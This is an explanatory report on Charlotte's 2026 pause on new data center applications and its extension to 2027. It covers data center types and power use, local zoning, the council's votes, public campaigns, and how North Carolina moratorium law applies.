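# Charlotte's 2026 Moratorium on New Data Centers

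## What Charlotte decided and the terms needed to follow it

On June 8, 2026, the city council of Charlotte, the largest city in North Carolina, voted unanimously to stop accepting applications for new data centers for 150 days, until November 5. A data center is a building that houses computers and the power and cooling equipment they need. On October 26 the council extended the halt until October 18, 2027, at the latest. Data centers already running in the city can keep running, and developers who had their approvals before June 8 can keep building. The City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists these terms. Turner's *Charlotte extends its data center moratorium for 11 months* (2026) reported that the October vote was also unanimous.

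Under a moratorium, a local government stops issuing one type of development approval for a set period, usually while it works out new rules. Charlotte's moratorium covers the acceptance, processing and approval of applications, but doesn't directly stop construction. The Axios headline *City of Charlotte bans new data center construction for 150 days* is therefore a little too strong, since crews are still working on projects that the city approved earlier. State law protects those projects, and a developer's right to finish one under the old rules is called a vested right.

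News outlets have described the extension as either 11 months or a year; WSOC-TV's *Charlotte City Council votes to extend pause on new data center developments* (2026) says a year. Counted from November 5, the extension is at most 347 days, which brings the whole pause to a little over 16 months. The pause could end sooner, because the extension's wording ("no later than") sets only an outer limit. Similarly, under the plan that staff presented in June, the original pause would have ended early if the council had adopted specific standards for data centers before November 5.

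The June vote is believed to have created the first citywide moratorium on new development in Charlotte's modern history, according to *Data center pause highlights growth debate* (Fahey, 2026), an article in the local business newsletter The Charlotte Ledger.

### What a data center does

When someone opens a video or checks a bank balance on a phone, the phone sends a request over the internet to a server, a computer somewhere else that finds the data and sends it back. "The cloud" is many of these servers, and a data center is a building that houses them, usually in long rows of racks with very few people around. Hospitals, schools, governments and businesses keep their records and run their software in data centers.

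Requests come in at all hours, so servers run constantly and need uninterrupted electricity. Many data centers therefore have duplicate systems and backup power for outages. Nearly all the electricity a server uses becomes heat, and without constant cooling the equipment would soon overheat and shut down.

How much cooling a data center needs depends on how densely its operator packs power into the building. In the City of Charlotte's *Data Centers Update* (2026), staff explained that servers for artificial intelligence have very different requirements from servers for ordinary cloud storage. They also explained that cooling systems that use less electricity tend to use more water.

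Charlotte's code of zoning and development rules, the Unified Development Ordinance (UDO), has its own name for these buildings, "telecommunications and data storage facility". The definition takes in any facility that only employees enter and that houses computer systems for sending and receiving information. Server farms and cloud storage fall under it, and so does telephone switching equipment. Size plays no part in it. A building the size of a supermarket and a campus of several million square feet are the same use in the code, and the pause borrows the code's definition. (Staff did propose leaving out computer rooms that mainly serve an organization's own operations, such as a hospital's.)

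### Edge, colocation and hyperscale

People in the industry classify data centers by size, based more on electric power than on floor area. The unit is the megawatt (MW), which is one million watts. It measures the rate of energy use, so a building that draws one megawatt for an hour uses one megawatt-hour of energy.

An edge data center is a small one close to its users, so data travels a shorter distance. A colocation data center rents space and power to many customers. Central Pines Regional Council's *Defining Data Centers* (2026), a guide for local governments in the Raleigh area, lists law firms, technology companies and smaller governments as typical tenants. A hyperscale data center is a very large one, often a campus of several buildings, that serves a major cloud or AI company.

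NAIOP Charlotte's *Data Centers in the Charlotte Region* (2026), a briefing for public officials from a trade group for commercial real estate developers, gives size ranges for the three types. The table shows these ranges alongside four projects that city staff listed in a June 1 presentation to a council committee (City of Charlotte, 2026).

| Type | Typical power | Charlotte project | Floor area (sq ft) | Expected power |
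|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 0.05–5 MW | American Tower, Hood Road | up to 40,000 | 3 MW |
| Colocation | up to 100 MW | Digital Realty, Uptown | 165,000 | 12 MW |
| Hyperscale | 100 MW and above | PowerHouse Charlotte, University City | 1,250,100 | 300–500 MW |
| Hyperscale | 100 MW and above | Digital Realty, Moores Chapel Road | 2,340,000, plus offices | 400 MW |

The hyperscale projects are larger and have more power per square foot. Digital Realty's campus on Moores Chapel Road would have about 14 times the floor area of its Uptown building and 33 times the power. PowerHouse's project has even more power per square foot.

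Central Pines Regional Council estimates that a 300 MW facility running continuously would use about 2.6 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, roughly as much as 250,000 American homes. At that rate, the Hood Road building would match about 2,500 homes and the Moores Chapel campus more than 330,000. These figures are upper limits because they assume each site draws its full power all year.

The size bands are a fairly recent convention. Older hyperscale sites typically connected to the grid at 20 to 50 MW, according to the same guide, which would put them in the middle of NAIOP Charlotte's colocation range today. Utilities now receive requests for campuses of 300 to 1,000 MW. The guide attributes these requests to demand for AI, which takes far more computing than storing files or streaming video.

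North Carolina has examples of both generations. Meta, the owner of Facebook, opened a data center in Forest City, west of Charlotte, in 2012. The site drew 30 MW in 2024. A developer has proposed one in Edgecombe County, in the east of the state, that would draw 900 MW. WFAE's *North Carolina data center developers are moving hyperscale projects forward at hyperspeed* (2026) makes this comparison and cites Rob Cox, an energy expert at UNC Charlotte, who said that until now most new data centers had been for things like "storing grandma's pictures" and that the shift to AI was only beginning.

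Duke Energy, the utility that serves Charlotte, was tracking 7.6 gigawatts (7,600 MW) of data center projects across its service area in May, according to Axios' *Charlotte City Council to finally debate data centers freeze* (2026). Cox pointed out that some proposals will never be built, because a developer may apply for power in North Carolina, Texas and Georgia at once and then build wherever the connection comes fastest. But Duke counted 5 of the 7.6 gigawatts as already under construction, which makes that part of the total much more reliable.

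### By right or by rezoning

Zoning divides a city into districts and lists what an owner may build in each. Charlotte's current zoning rules are in the UDO, which took effect on June 1, 2023, according to the city's *Zoning Ordinance* page. A developer can get a building approved under these rules in two ways.

If the type of building is on the district's list, the owner may build it by right. City staff check the developer's construction plans against written standards, such as those for height, landscaping and distance from the property line. If the plans comply, the developer gets the permits. There is no council vote or public hearing, so neighbors may first learn of the project when the land is cleared. Before the pause, Charlotte allowed data centers by right in eight zoning districts, including on land next to homes and in Uptown, the city's center, according to Axios' *Charlotte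 City Council will vote on 150-day data center moratorium* (2026).

If the district does not allow the building, the owner has to petition for a rezoning, a change in the land's zoning. The petition goes through a public hearing, a review by the zoning committee of the city's planning commission, and then a council vote. The City of Charlotte's *Rezoning Petition 2026-010*, an ordinary case concerning four acres near Interstate 485, had its hearing on May 18, 2026, and its committee session on June 2. The council approved it on June 15, four weeks after the hearing.

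Many rezonings are conditional, meaning the council approves a particular site plan along with the new zoning and the developer must follow that plan. Denials are rare. Douglas Welton, who chairs the planning commission and its zoning committee, told Fahey he had seen three in six years.

Of the four projects on the staff list, only the 12 MW building in Uptown was by right. The council approved a conditional rezoning for the PowerHouse campus in 2023, and the petitioner, Rhyne Land Holdings, stated in its plan that the purpose was a data center development on about 124 acres. The Moores Chapel campus also went through a conditional rezoning, in 2025. Some of the coverage leaves the impression that nobody voted on Charlotte's giant data centers. Axios described the by-right rule, then turned to the PowerHouse campus and quoted a University City resident, Antoinette Mingo: "We really didn't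 have a say in this." Her complaint may be fair as an account of how little information reached the neighbors.

American Tower's project on Hood Road, in east Charlotte, needs a rezoning because the land is zoned for houses. The council was due to hold the rezoning hearing on June 15, a week after it voted for the pause. The city then postponed it until after November 5, according to WSOC-TV's *Charlotte delays data center hearing after 150‑day moratorium* (2026). With the extension, the wait could last until October 2027.

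The council could already reject rezonings, so for a project like the one on Hood Road, the pause mostly postpones a decision the council already controlled. The council had no such control over by-right projects, but developers cannot file new ones during the pause. Permanently removing data centers from the by-right list would be much harder, because since 2024 state law has required a landowner's consent to down-zoning, which includes any such reduction in what the owner may build.

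### How many data centers there are

North Carolina has about 100 data centers, according to WFAE, and they account for up to 3% of the state's energy demand. Baxtel's *North Carolina Data Center Market* lists 107 facilities, while DC Byte's *North Carolina* lists 76. DC Byte also gives a total of 3,630 MW for the state, but that includes projects still under construction or in early planning. The country has more than 4,000 data centers in operation, according to Axios' *What even is a data center?*, and developers were building or planning nearly 3,000 more by late 2025.

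Published counts for Charlotte itself differ much more, and the higher ones should be read carefully. Data Center Map's *Charlotte Data Centers*, an industry directory, listed 43 in August 2026, which is consistent with the "over 40" that sometimes appears in print. But the directory covers the wider Charlotte market, and 15 of the 43 entries are in other towns, including Statesville, Kings Mountain and Forest City. It also lists Meta's Forest City campus four times, once as a whole and once for each of three buildings.

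That leaves 28 entries in Charlotte. Three of them, the PowerHouse campus and the two Digital Realty projects in the table above, have not opened, and a fourth is a planned AI campus with no street address. Several of the remaining 24 share a building because one company owns it and another rents space. Counting by street address leaves 18 places in the city.

Kadoa's *US Datacenter Tracker* lists fewer operational sites in Charlotte, 13. It leaves out some companies that Data Center Map includes, such as TierPoint, and includes at least one, CaroNet, that Data Center Map does not, so neither list is complete. A reasonable estimate for the city proper is between a dozen and two dozen working sites. Most are small compared with what developers now propose. One of Data Center Map's 43 entries, a Cogent Communications facility on East Trade Street, has nearly 3,000 square feet of space.

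## How the council came to its votes in June and October 2026

Council member LaWana Mayfield told Axios in June that Charlotte has always had data centers, but not on the scale of the new ones. She had raised the subject with the council in 2023. JD Mazuera Arias, whose east Charlotte district includes the Hood Road site, took the issue to the city attorney as soon as he joined the council in December 2025. City staff had only recently begun serious work on it when the council first voted, in late April 2026, according to *Charlotte, N.C., Mayor’s Vote Chills Data Center Moratorium*, Government Technology's reprint of a Charlotte Observer report.

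The council went on to vote five times in six months on the pause or on hearings about it.

| Date (2026) | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 27 | Hold a public hearing on data centers | Failed: 5–5, then the mayor voted no |
| May 11 | Hold a hearing on May 26 | Passed unanimously |
| June 8 | Pause applications for 150 days | Passed unanimously |
| September 28 | Hold a hearing on an extension on October 12 | Passed |
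| October 26 | Extend the pause to October 18, 2027, at the latest | Passed unanimously |

### The tied vote in April

The April motion concerned only a hearing, but City Attorney Andrea Leslie-Fite told members that a moratorium of more than about two months requires a hearing first. Voting against the hearing therefore meant, in practice, putting off the moratorium.

Dimple Ajmera, an at-large member who lives near the Hood Road site, made the motion. In WFAE's *Charlotte council member calls for a pause on new data centers* (2026), she said planning staff had told her that new rules would take three to six months to write. Her main reason for a pause was to cover those months. She also cited the drought then spreading across the state and said that data centers bring three to five jobs, not hundreds. Ajmera welcomed Mayor Vi Lyles's offer of a discussion at the May 11 meeting but wanted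 the council to act as well.

Joi Mayo, Mazuera Arias, Mayfield and Victoria Watlington voted with her. Dante Anderson, Ed Driggs, Malcolm Graham, James Mitchell and Kimberly Owens voted against. Mayor Lyles, who votes only to break a tie, voted no, saying she was uncomfortable talking about something without research and information.

Driggs, who represents part of south Charlotte, agreed with an abrupt halt but objected to the process, because the council did not know which projects were in the pipeline or how a moratorium would affect them. Owens, also from south Charlotte, said she knew too little to send the message that a moratorium would send, and wanted to understand her own thoughts before hearing from a roomful of people. She also worried that pushing data centers offshore could put residents at greater risk than siting them well at home.

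The members who voted no said they might support a moratorium later, so the council was less divided than the 5–5 vote makes it look. Renee Perkins Johnson missed the meeting. Fahey reported that she praised the pause in June as "people-first leadership," so with her there, the council might well have approved the hearing 6–5.

Mazuera Arias closed the meeting with an angry speech about the council's inaction. He asked whether the council's procedures make it easier to advance developers' priorities than to take up families' concerns.

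Four days before the vote, the developer Eco TIP West sued Chatham County, near Raleigh, over a one-year moratorium there. Axios reported in May that the risk of a similar suit was also making some Charlotte council members cautious.

### The May 11 briefing

Staff had said they would need several months to study data centers and draft rules, but the council asked them to present what they had on May 11. According to the City of Charlotte's timeline, the briefing covered data centers in general and where the city stood with current projects, roughly the information Lyles and Driggs had said was missing. Staff also told members that one site under construction near University Place could use up to 1.2 million gallons of water a day in summer. WFAE's *Charlotte City Council weighs data center moratorium amid water, power concerns* compared that to the use of 4,000 homes. Duke Energy was invited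 to the meeting but did not attend, Axios reported.

Ajmera again moved for a public hearing. This time Driggs seconded the motion, and it passed unanimously, according to tldrgov's *City Council Business Meeting* (2026), a copy of the meeting record. The briefing probably did much to persuade the April opponents, since most of their stated objections were about missing information. They had also faced two more weeks of public pressure.

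The same night, the council scheduled a May 26 hearing, a June 1 committee meeting and a June 8 vote on a 150-day pause. Ajmera had been asking for 90 days, while the planners estimated that writing rules could take up to six months. Mazuera Arias said "legal risk should not take precedence over human risk" and thought the council should have acted already.

### The campaign and the public hearing

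Neighbors of two projects drove much of the opposition. In east Charlotte, American Tower still needed a rezoning for its Hood Road data center, so residents had a chance of stopping it. Their petition had nearly 5,000 signatures by May 8 and nearly 6,000 by May 26. In University City, construction of the PowerHouse campus had already begun, and a pause could not stop it. Antoinette Mingo, who lives less than two miles away, urged the city to change its rules so that later projects would face closer scrutiny, according to WSOC-TV's *Committee recommends longer pause on Charlotte data center approvals*.

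WFDD's *Charlotte residents demand moratorium on data centers during public hearing* (2026) pointed out that Hood Road became the focus of local fears about hyperscale data centers even though it is far too small to be one.

One of the two prominent organized groups was Action NC, a nonprofit advocacy group. It wanted the city to use a moratorium to require on-site renewable power generation, strict limits on water use, and community benefits agreements, in which a developer makes promises to the surrounding neighborhood. Its political director, Robert Dawkins, told Fahey that the group did not oppose data centers outright.

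The other group was the Party for Socialism and Liberation (PSL), which has about 60 members in Charlotte, according to WFAE's *Charlotte votes raise questions about business influence and ‘the Charlotte Way’*. Protesters from the group carried printed signs calling for a ban, but one member, Susanna Chen, told WFAE that she supported the potential benefits of AI and mainly objected to how the data centers were being built.

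PSL's opponents gave it much of the credit. Rob Nanfelt, head of the Real Estate and Building Industry Coalition, a local trade group, wrote to its members about "radical and angry socialists" at the hearing. The political newsletter writer apdillon reprinted one of his reports in *Quick Hit* and suggested that PSL's role supported claims of foreign backing for campaigns against data centers, but offered no evidence of this in Charlotte. PSL may well have supplied many of the 50 or so people who protested outside the Government Center before the May 26 hearing. But PSL is too small to account for the petition, and many speakers inside had other affiliations or lived near a proposed site.

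Five of the 36 people who spoke at the hearing did not support a moratorium, according to Bisnow's *Charlotte Locals Speak Out Against Data Centers*, which cited The Charlotte Ledger's count. In WFAE's *Speakers at public hearing mostly in favor of data center moratorium* (2026), Fahey described about five speakers as neutral or opposed, many from the real estate industry. WFDD counted at least three outright opponents, so one or two of the five were probably neutral. Hearings attract people with strong views, so the count is a better guide to who had organized than to citywide opinion.

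Supporters of the pause wanted different things from it. Kasey Moraveck, an attorney with the Southern Environmental Law Center, asked the council to treat hyperscale data centers as a new industrial use and require a special permit for each one, which would give the public a say even when no rezoning is needed. Other speakers wanted health assessments or size limits, and some asked the council to revoke existing approvals. Craig Reynolds, a business executive, got one of the warmer receptions. He backed the moratorium but asked how Charlotte could become a national leader in digital infrastructure without using up its land, water and power.

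Collin Brown, a land use attorney who opposed the moratorium, struggled to be heard over the crowd as he argued that data centers were becoming critical infrastructure, like roads. The crowd booed Larry Shaheen, a commercial real estate lawyer who also opposed it, when he told the council that it had no power to halt a project already under construction.

### The June vote

On June 1 the council's Transportation, Planning and Development Committee reviewed the staff's plan. *Charlotte City Council inches closer to 150-day data center moratorium* (Montes Lara, 2026) reports that Deputity City Manager Alyson Craig said developers who filed a full set of construction plans before the moratorium began would be exempt. Staff also presented a list of projects in the pipeline, which Driggs had found missing in April. The Office of Sustainability would lead a team from planning, the water utility,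 the city attorney's office, Mecklenburg County's public health staff and other departments, and an outside environmental consultant would do independent research.

Exempting approved projects probably made a unanimous vote easier, because it reduced the legal risk and the harm to companies that had already spent money. Watlington, who had voted for the hearing in April, defended the exemption in a social media post, writing that companies spend millions relying on the city's approval (quoted in WFAE's *Charlotte City Council will hold a vote on a 150-day data center*, 2026).

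At the June 8 meeting, members mostly presented the pause as time to learn. Ajmera said it would let the council do its homework. Watlington hoped everyone could first agree on the facts and then talk about policy, according to WFAE's *Charlotte City Council approves 150-day data center moratorium* (2026). Johnson said that a year earlier she had called a moratorium "the 'm word'" because nobody at the city would have mentioned one. The crowd chanted "The people, united, will never be defeated" after the vote.

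### Was it a vote against business?

Some business leaders thought the vote showed that they were losing influence at city hall, and they talked about the end of the "Charlotte Way." Shaheen, who is also an attorney for Nanfelt's coalition, described it to WFAE as local groups and government working out solutions together and then moving forward. He accused some council members of wanting to tear down an approach that had built the city over 80 years. Mark Vitner, a Wells Fargo economist, said that government, labor and business no longer worked together in Charlotte.

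Graham, whom WFAE described as generally business-friendly, agreed that the corporate community was now "in the passenger seat" in some cases. Mazuera Arias welcomed the change and called it democracy. Ajmera saw the pause as the ordinary due diligence that businesses do before they invest.

Others thought the vote was mainly about data centers. Liz Morrell, who directs public policy research at the Charlotte Urban Institute, told Fahey she would be surprised if the council began pausing other kinds of development. Some nearby communities had adopted moratoriums because of growth in general. Troutman, north of Charlotte, had a 30-month one because it was short of wastewater capacity. In her view, Charlotte's was different because it came from broader concerns about data centers, although it did set a precedent. Douglas Welton, the planning commission chair, also thought fear of data centers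 was the main cause, but he had noticed a wider change too. He called it "shocking" that council members had moved in April to deny two rezonings that included affordable or workforce housing, though both rezonings eventually passed.

The June vote alone is weak evidence that the council had turned against business. Members who had hesitated in April voted for the pause, but on the same night the council voted 10–1 to approve incentives of $2.9 million for Averitt Express, a freight company, and $1 million for Capital Group, an investment firm. Skepticism about data centers also extended beyond the left, since the Republican-led General Assembly was considering ending some of their tax exemptions.

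A vote on toll lanes a few weeks earlier is better evidence that business influence had weakened. The Charlotte Regional Business Alliance lobbied to keep a plan for toll lanes on Interstate 77, but the council rejected it 6–5, giving up $700 million in potential funding. Graham cast a key vote against the lanes after hearing from residents of west Charlotte. Fahey also pointed to the 2027 mayoral race, which gives local politicians a reason to court influential Democratic groups. Business influence may have weakened in 2026, but the pause would probably have passed either way.

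### The 150 days

The city divided the pause into two 75-day halves. Until August 22, staff would study the effects of data centers and how other communities regulate them. From August 23 to November 5, staff would propose any changes to city rules, and the council would hold a hearing and vote.

A focus group met on July 9 to review staff findings and identify gaps. The City of Charlotte listed 19 members, including environmental advocates, commercial developers, utility experts, academics and neighborhood leaders. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry trade group, was a member. Reynolds and three other speakers from the May hearing were also members.

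Most of the public engagement started late in the schedule. When staff presented their plan for it to the council committee on August 3, day 56 of the pause, the city had not finished choosing the task force that would recommend policy to the council. Each of the 11 council members would pick one person, and staff would add others from advisory bodies and business districts.

City of Charlotte's *Data Centers* (2026), a notice from August 18, names 19 members. Dawkins of Action NC is an at-large appointee. The District 4 member, Toni Mingo, is apparently the same University City resident who had complained about the PowerHouse campus. Other members include Jeff Robbins of the environmental group Clean AIRE NC, Welton, and the representatives of three business districts. No member is listed as affiliated with a data center company or trade group, although the city planned to have technical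 experts at the meetings to answer questions.

Staff proposed covering nine parts of a data center policy in seven meetings between August 14 and September 24, with the last held only if needed. The first meeting dealt largely with background, such as how by-right approval differs from a conditional rezoning and which powers belong to the county, according to Govly's short summary, *Data Centers Task Force Meeting #1* (2026). Members also discussed treating data centers differently according to their size.

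The city also held six public sessions between September 2 and September 29, four in person and two online. It ran a survey from August 25 to October 2 (City of Charlotte, *Data Centers*, 2026). The city planned for the survey to ask residents to rank their concerns and say which solutions they might support (City of Charlotte, *City Outlines Data Center Engagement Opportunities for Community*, 2026).

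The city's question-and-answer page, last updated on October 28, does not include survey results or task force recommendations. According to the page, staff compiled feedback from the public sessions for the council, and the task force will use the extension to review research, meet policy experts and "consolidate" its recommendations. The task force had therefore not finished its main job as the original pause neared its end.

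Staff summarized public opinion on August 3, before the survey opened. They reported that residents were worried about water, electricity demand, utility bills, heat, noise and pollution near their homes. Residents also wanted earlier notice of projects and clearer standards, and they wanted data center operators to pay a fair share of energy and water costs. Much of this matches what people had said at the May hearing, so the summary may mostly reflect the views of residents who were already involved.

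### Why the council extended the pause

The survey closed on October 2, which left less than five weeks to use its results, finish a draft policy, publish it, hold a hearing and vote. Staff had listed an extension as one of two possible outcomes as early as August 3.

The effort to extend the moratorium began at a committee meeting on September 8. Craig said that staff might ask for nine more months to work on issues such as air pollution monitoring and noise limits, and the committee approved the request, according to WFAE's *Charlotte could extend data center moratorium by nine months* (2026). WSOC-TV attributed the request to the task force and reported another argument for it, that the city should make all its changes at once because adopting rules piece by piece might require more moratoriums later and would create more uncertainty for businesses. The city also wanted time to consult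 state agencies and study other cities' policies.

By then the city had held only one of its six public sessions, and the survey had been open for two weeks. The request seems to have come more from this unfinished work than from anything residents said in September.

WFAE reported that the full council would vote on the extension on September 14, but staff only gave an update that night. On September 28, the council set a hearing for October 12. According to WSOC-TV's *Charlotte City Council eyes data center moratorium extension* (2026), the city wanted more time with research on the impacts of data centers by the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organization, and staff still had to do technical research on possible tools such as cooling standards and "capacity verification."

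The proposed extension had grown to as much as 11 months by the October 12 hearing. Turner (2026) reported in *Ahead of data center vote, City Council hears from residents* that residents asked the council to extend the ban, while workers asked for it to be lifted. State law allows an extension only if a city can show good-faith progress and new facts that justify more time.

All the members who voted on October 26 supported the extension. Owens, who in April had doubted that a moratorium was the right message, now said the council had no other option, according to Turner. That slightly overstates the case, because the council could have adopted a few rules by November 5 and left the rest for later. But staff wanted to avoid that approach, and if the pause had expired, developers could have filed by-right plans again under the old rules.

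Members also wanted to wait and see whether the General Assembly would change local governments' power to regulate data centers, set state rules for the industry, or pass a proposed two-year statewide moratorium that had bipartisan support. They brought up the legislature several times that night, WSOC-TV reported. Mazuera Arias hoped the state would return some of the city's authority over how land is developed.

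Some council members passed on a complaint from labor unions that the moratorium was keeping union workers from getting new work. The PowerHouse campus and the two Digital Realty projects can all continue, so the pause doesn't take away jobs there. The unions could lose work on projects that developers would otherwise have started, but that loss is hard to measure. The city tracks inquiries and attempted applications during the pause, which would give at least a rough idea of how many such projects there are.

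Anderson, who had voted against the April hearing, called data centers an economic opportunity that was expanding across the country. Mayfield wanted to know how far they should be from existing and planned homes.

During the extension, the city plans to hire a consultant to work on detailed requirements and the wording of the new rules. Staff will also coordinate with the bodies that regulate matters beyond the city's control. The task force will keep meeting. The city has also promised more public sessions but had not published a timeline for them when it updated its page on October 28.

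## What North Carolina law requires of a moratorium

The North Carolina General Assembly explicitly authorized local moratoriums in 2005 and attached conditions to them, according to a legal summary by the UNC School of Government, which trains and advises local officials. The current rules are in the state statute *§ 160D-107. Moratoria*.

Cities and counties may place a temporary moratorium on "any development approval required by law," which includes zoning permits, building permits and subdivision plans. The main exception is that they may not halt approvals in order to write new plans or rules for residential uses. The UNC School of Government's *Hit the Pause Button*, a guide for local officials, reads that exception narrowly. A town without enough water or sewer capacity can apparently still halt all kinds of development, including homes, because its purpose is not to write housing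 rules. Data centers aren't residential, so the exception did not prevent Charlotte's moratorium. The statute also protects certain projects already under way.

North Carolina law sets no maximum length for a moratorium, but the duration must be "reasonable in light of the specific conditions" behind it and no longer than the local government needs to resolve them. In a 2008 survey by the UNC School of Government, nearly a fifth of the cities and counties that responded had adopted a moratorium in the previous three years, typically for six months. Charlotte's original 150-day moratorium was close to that length, but the extended one, at up to 16 months, is much longer.

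Unlike some states, North Carolina doesn't let a city quickly adopt interim zoning rules while it works on permanent ones. A city that wants to hold off applications in the meantime therefore has few options besides a moratorium.

### The 60-day line and Charlotte's calendar

In April, the city attorney correctly said that a moratorium of more than about two months requires a hearing first. Shorter ones also require a hearing, unless there is an imminent and substantial threat to public health or safety. For a moratorium of 60 days or less, the city must publish one newspaper notice at least seven days before the hearing. For a longer one, it must publish two notices in separate calendar weeks, the first 10 to 25 days before the hearing.

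The council voted on May 11 to hold its hearing on May 26, so the first notice had to appear by May 16. Staff described this to the council as a two-week notice period. The law would have allowed a hearing a few days earlier, but not in the same week as the May 11 vote. Section 160D-107 did not require the council to wait 13 days after the hearing to vote on June 8. The council used part of that time for the June 1 committee review.

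A 60-day pause might have started about a week sooner, but it would have expired before the city's task force first met on August 14. Extending it beyond 60 days would also have required the longer notice, so the city would have gained very little.

Under the same rule, the council could not legally hold the final vote that WFAE had expected on September 14, because it had not yet held a hearing. Michelle Alfini of WSOC-TV reported that the council would first have to approve the committee's recommendation, then hold a hearing and then vote. On September 28, the council scheduled the hearing, which it held 14 days later.

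### The four written statements

A moratorium ordinance must contain four written statements when the council adopts it. Staff outlined Charlotte's statements in a June 1 presentation, a week before the vote (City of Charlotte, 2026). The ordinance itself may give fuller versions.

| What the ordinance must state | Staff's proposed answer |
|---|---|
| The problem, the alternatives the city considered, and why they were not adequate | Concerns about environmental impacts, energy and water; growth in demand and in the size of data centers; limited legal authority and a need to review performance standards |
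| The approvals covered, and how pausing them addresses the problem | Acceptance, processing and approval of applications for new telecommunications and data storage facilities; a chance to research their effects |
| The end date, and why that length is necessary | November 5, or the adoption of specific data center standards if that comes first; time for research and consultation |
| The actions planned, and their schedule | Independent research and recommendations by an environmental consultant; a staff group to study solutions elsewhere; consultation with the council and residents; council adoption of any changes |

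**The problem and the alternatives.** Staff had some figures but listed their topics of concern without them. Their point about size is easy to support. WHQR's *Charlotte City Council to host public meeting on 150-day data center moratorium* reported that an inventory of the city's tax parcels found one million square feet of server rooms, IT closets and data centers. The PowerHouse and Moores Chapel campuses alone would add about 3.6 million.

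The answer on alternatives is the weakest of the four, because staff didn't name any. Their reference to limited legal authority implies one, removing data centers from the districts that allow them by right, but the 2024 down-zoning law prevents that without the owners' consent. The Real Estate and Building Industry Coalition (REBIC, 2026) wrote to the council on June 5 and proposed working groups and joint planning with Duke Energy instead of a moratorium. The city could also have written new rules while it kept accepting applications.

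The state's permit choice rule provides a good reply to both suggestions. A developer who files a complete application before the rules change can choose the old rules, so a city that spends months drafting rules in public gives developers warning and time to file. Staff's proposed answer doesn't include this argument, which would have explained better than anything on the slide why the city needed to stop taking applications.

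The moratorium is most precise about which approvals it covers. It uses the definition of data centers already in the UDO, so permit staff can tell which applications to refuse. In the same presentation, staff listed 12 other North Carolina communities with moratoriums, none of which had defined data centers beforehand.

The connection to the problem is looser. Staff singled out hyperscale facilities as a reason for the moratorium, but the definition has no size threshold, so the pause also holds up the 3 MW project on Hood Road. A critic could reasonably ask why the city needed to stop small data centers to study large ones. The city could answer that its code had no size categories and that the pause was partly for deciding whether to create them.

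The moratorium has an exact end date, November 5, but the reason staff gave for it, time to research and consult, would fit a pause of almost any length. City planners' estimate that new rules would take three to six months to write would have justified the length better, since 150 days is about five months.

The provision for an early end makes the moratorium easier to defend, since the law doesn't allow a moratorium to outlast the problem it addresses. The provision may also have discouraged the city from adopting rules in stages. Staff's outline did not define "specific standards," so a single new noise rule in September could arguably have ended the whole pause and let developers file by-right plans before the other rules were ready. WSOC-TV reported a related worry in September, that piecemeal rules might require further moratoriums.

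**The actions and schedule.** On June 1, staff named concrete tasks but gave no dates within the 150 days. The council seems to have adopted something more detailed. In an August notice, the City of Charlotte said the moratorium included "a specific timeline for research, feedback and policy change recommendations," and the city divided the period into two 75-day phases. Those commitments became more important in the fall because, under state law, an extension depends partly on whether the city did what it had promised.

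### Did the October extension meet the legal test?

The statute's test for extending a moratorium is stricter than Charlotte staff's August 3 summary, which mentioned only "good-faith efforts" and new facts. A local government must have taken "all reasonable and feasible steps" that it proposed in the original ordinance, so a city could work in good faith and still fail by skipping a step it had proposed and could reasonably have taken. New facts and conditions must also justify the extra time, and the extension ordinance must identify them and provide all four statements again.

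Charlotte has a fairly good case that it took the steps it promised. It set up the staff group, studied other cities' rules, appointed a task force and held six public sessions. It also obtained a report from the World Resources Institute on the effects of data centers and on what other local governments are doing.

In June, staff proposed that an environmental consultant do independent research and make recommendations. The World Resources Institute report assesses some effects specific to Charlotte but makes no direct recommendations for the city's policies, according to the City of Charlotte. A challenger could argue that the consultant the city now plans to hire for the extension could have done that work over the summer. The task force's unfinished recommendations are probably less of a legal problem, since the task force wasn't among the steps staff outlined on June 1.

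It is harder to judge whether the city had new facts. Council member Dimple Ajmera argued in September that too little time remained to address residents' concerns thoroughly, as Alfini reported. That explains why the city wanted an extension, but a shortage of time is not really a new fact about data centers. The World Resources Institute's research is more likely to count as one, because the council did not have it in June. If the research identified effects that the city's draft rules did not cover, the city could fairly say it had learned something that required more work.

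Changes at the General Assembly could also count, though only some were new. Staff had identified at least nine bills related to data centers by June 1. By August 3, they were also describing a state budget provision to end the sales tax exemption for data centers' electricity. Their summary of Senate Bill 730, a proposal to regulate large data centers, had also gained a requirement for closed-loop cooling, which reuses water. The proposed two-year statewide moratorium that members discussed in October does not appear in staff's June or August summaries, so it may have been more recent.

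Waiting for the legislature is a risky reason for a long pause, however, because the city doesn't control when the legislature acts. If Charlotte can write useful rules under its present powers, it will have trouble showing that it needs to wait for new powers. Council member Ed Driggs told colleagues on October 26 that they had "the freedom of the duration of the moratorium" to do what they thought necessary, WSOC-TV reported. He may have meant only that the council could use the whole period for its work. If he meant that the council could make the moratorium any length, the law doesn't allow that.

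The extra time also grew from nine months in the September request to more than 11 in the final vote. The city would need to explain those additional weeks if someone challenged the length. Its plans to hire a consultant, draft the rules and consult other regulators are probably the best explanation, since the city can schedule and finish those tasks.

The extension looks defensible but more vulnerable to a legal challenge than the original pause. The October ordinance's account of new facts would matter a great deal in court.

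### How a landowner can challenge a moratorium

Anyone "aggrieved" by a moratorium may ask a state court to order the local government to stop enforcing it. In Charlotte, that would include a landowner or developer who wanted to file plans for a data center. The court must schedule an expedited hearing, and trial and appeals courts must give the case priority. Speed matters because an ordinary lawsuit could easily outlast a 150-day moratorium.

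The local government has to prove that it followed the required procedures. The statute refers to "the procedural requirements of this subsection," but the subsection on court review contains no procedures for adopting a moratorium. In its legal summary, the UNC School of Government interprets the phrase as the procedures for adopting one. The School's *Hit the Pause Button* describes the burden more broadly, saying the local government must show that it complied with the statutory requirements for moratoriums.

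Under either reading, Charlotte would have to prove that it published the newspaper notices and held the hearings, and would probably have to show that each ordinance contained the four statements. The choice of reading matters more for questions of judgment, such as whether the city needs until October 2027. A landowner would probably have to prove that the moratorium's length is unreasonable under the narrower reading, while the city might have to prove that it is reasonable under the broader one.

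A challenger can attack the moratorium as a whole or argue that it doesn't apply to a particular project. Eco TIP (2026) did both in its complaint against Chatham County.

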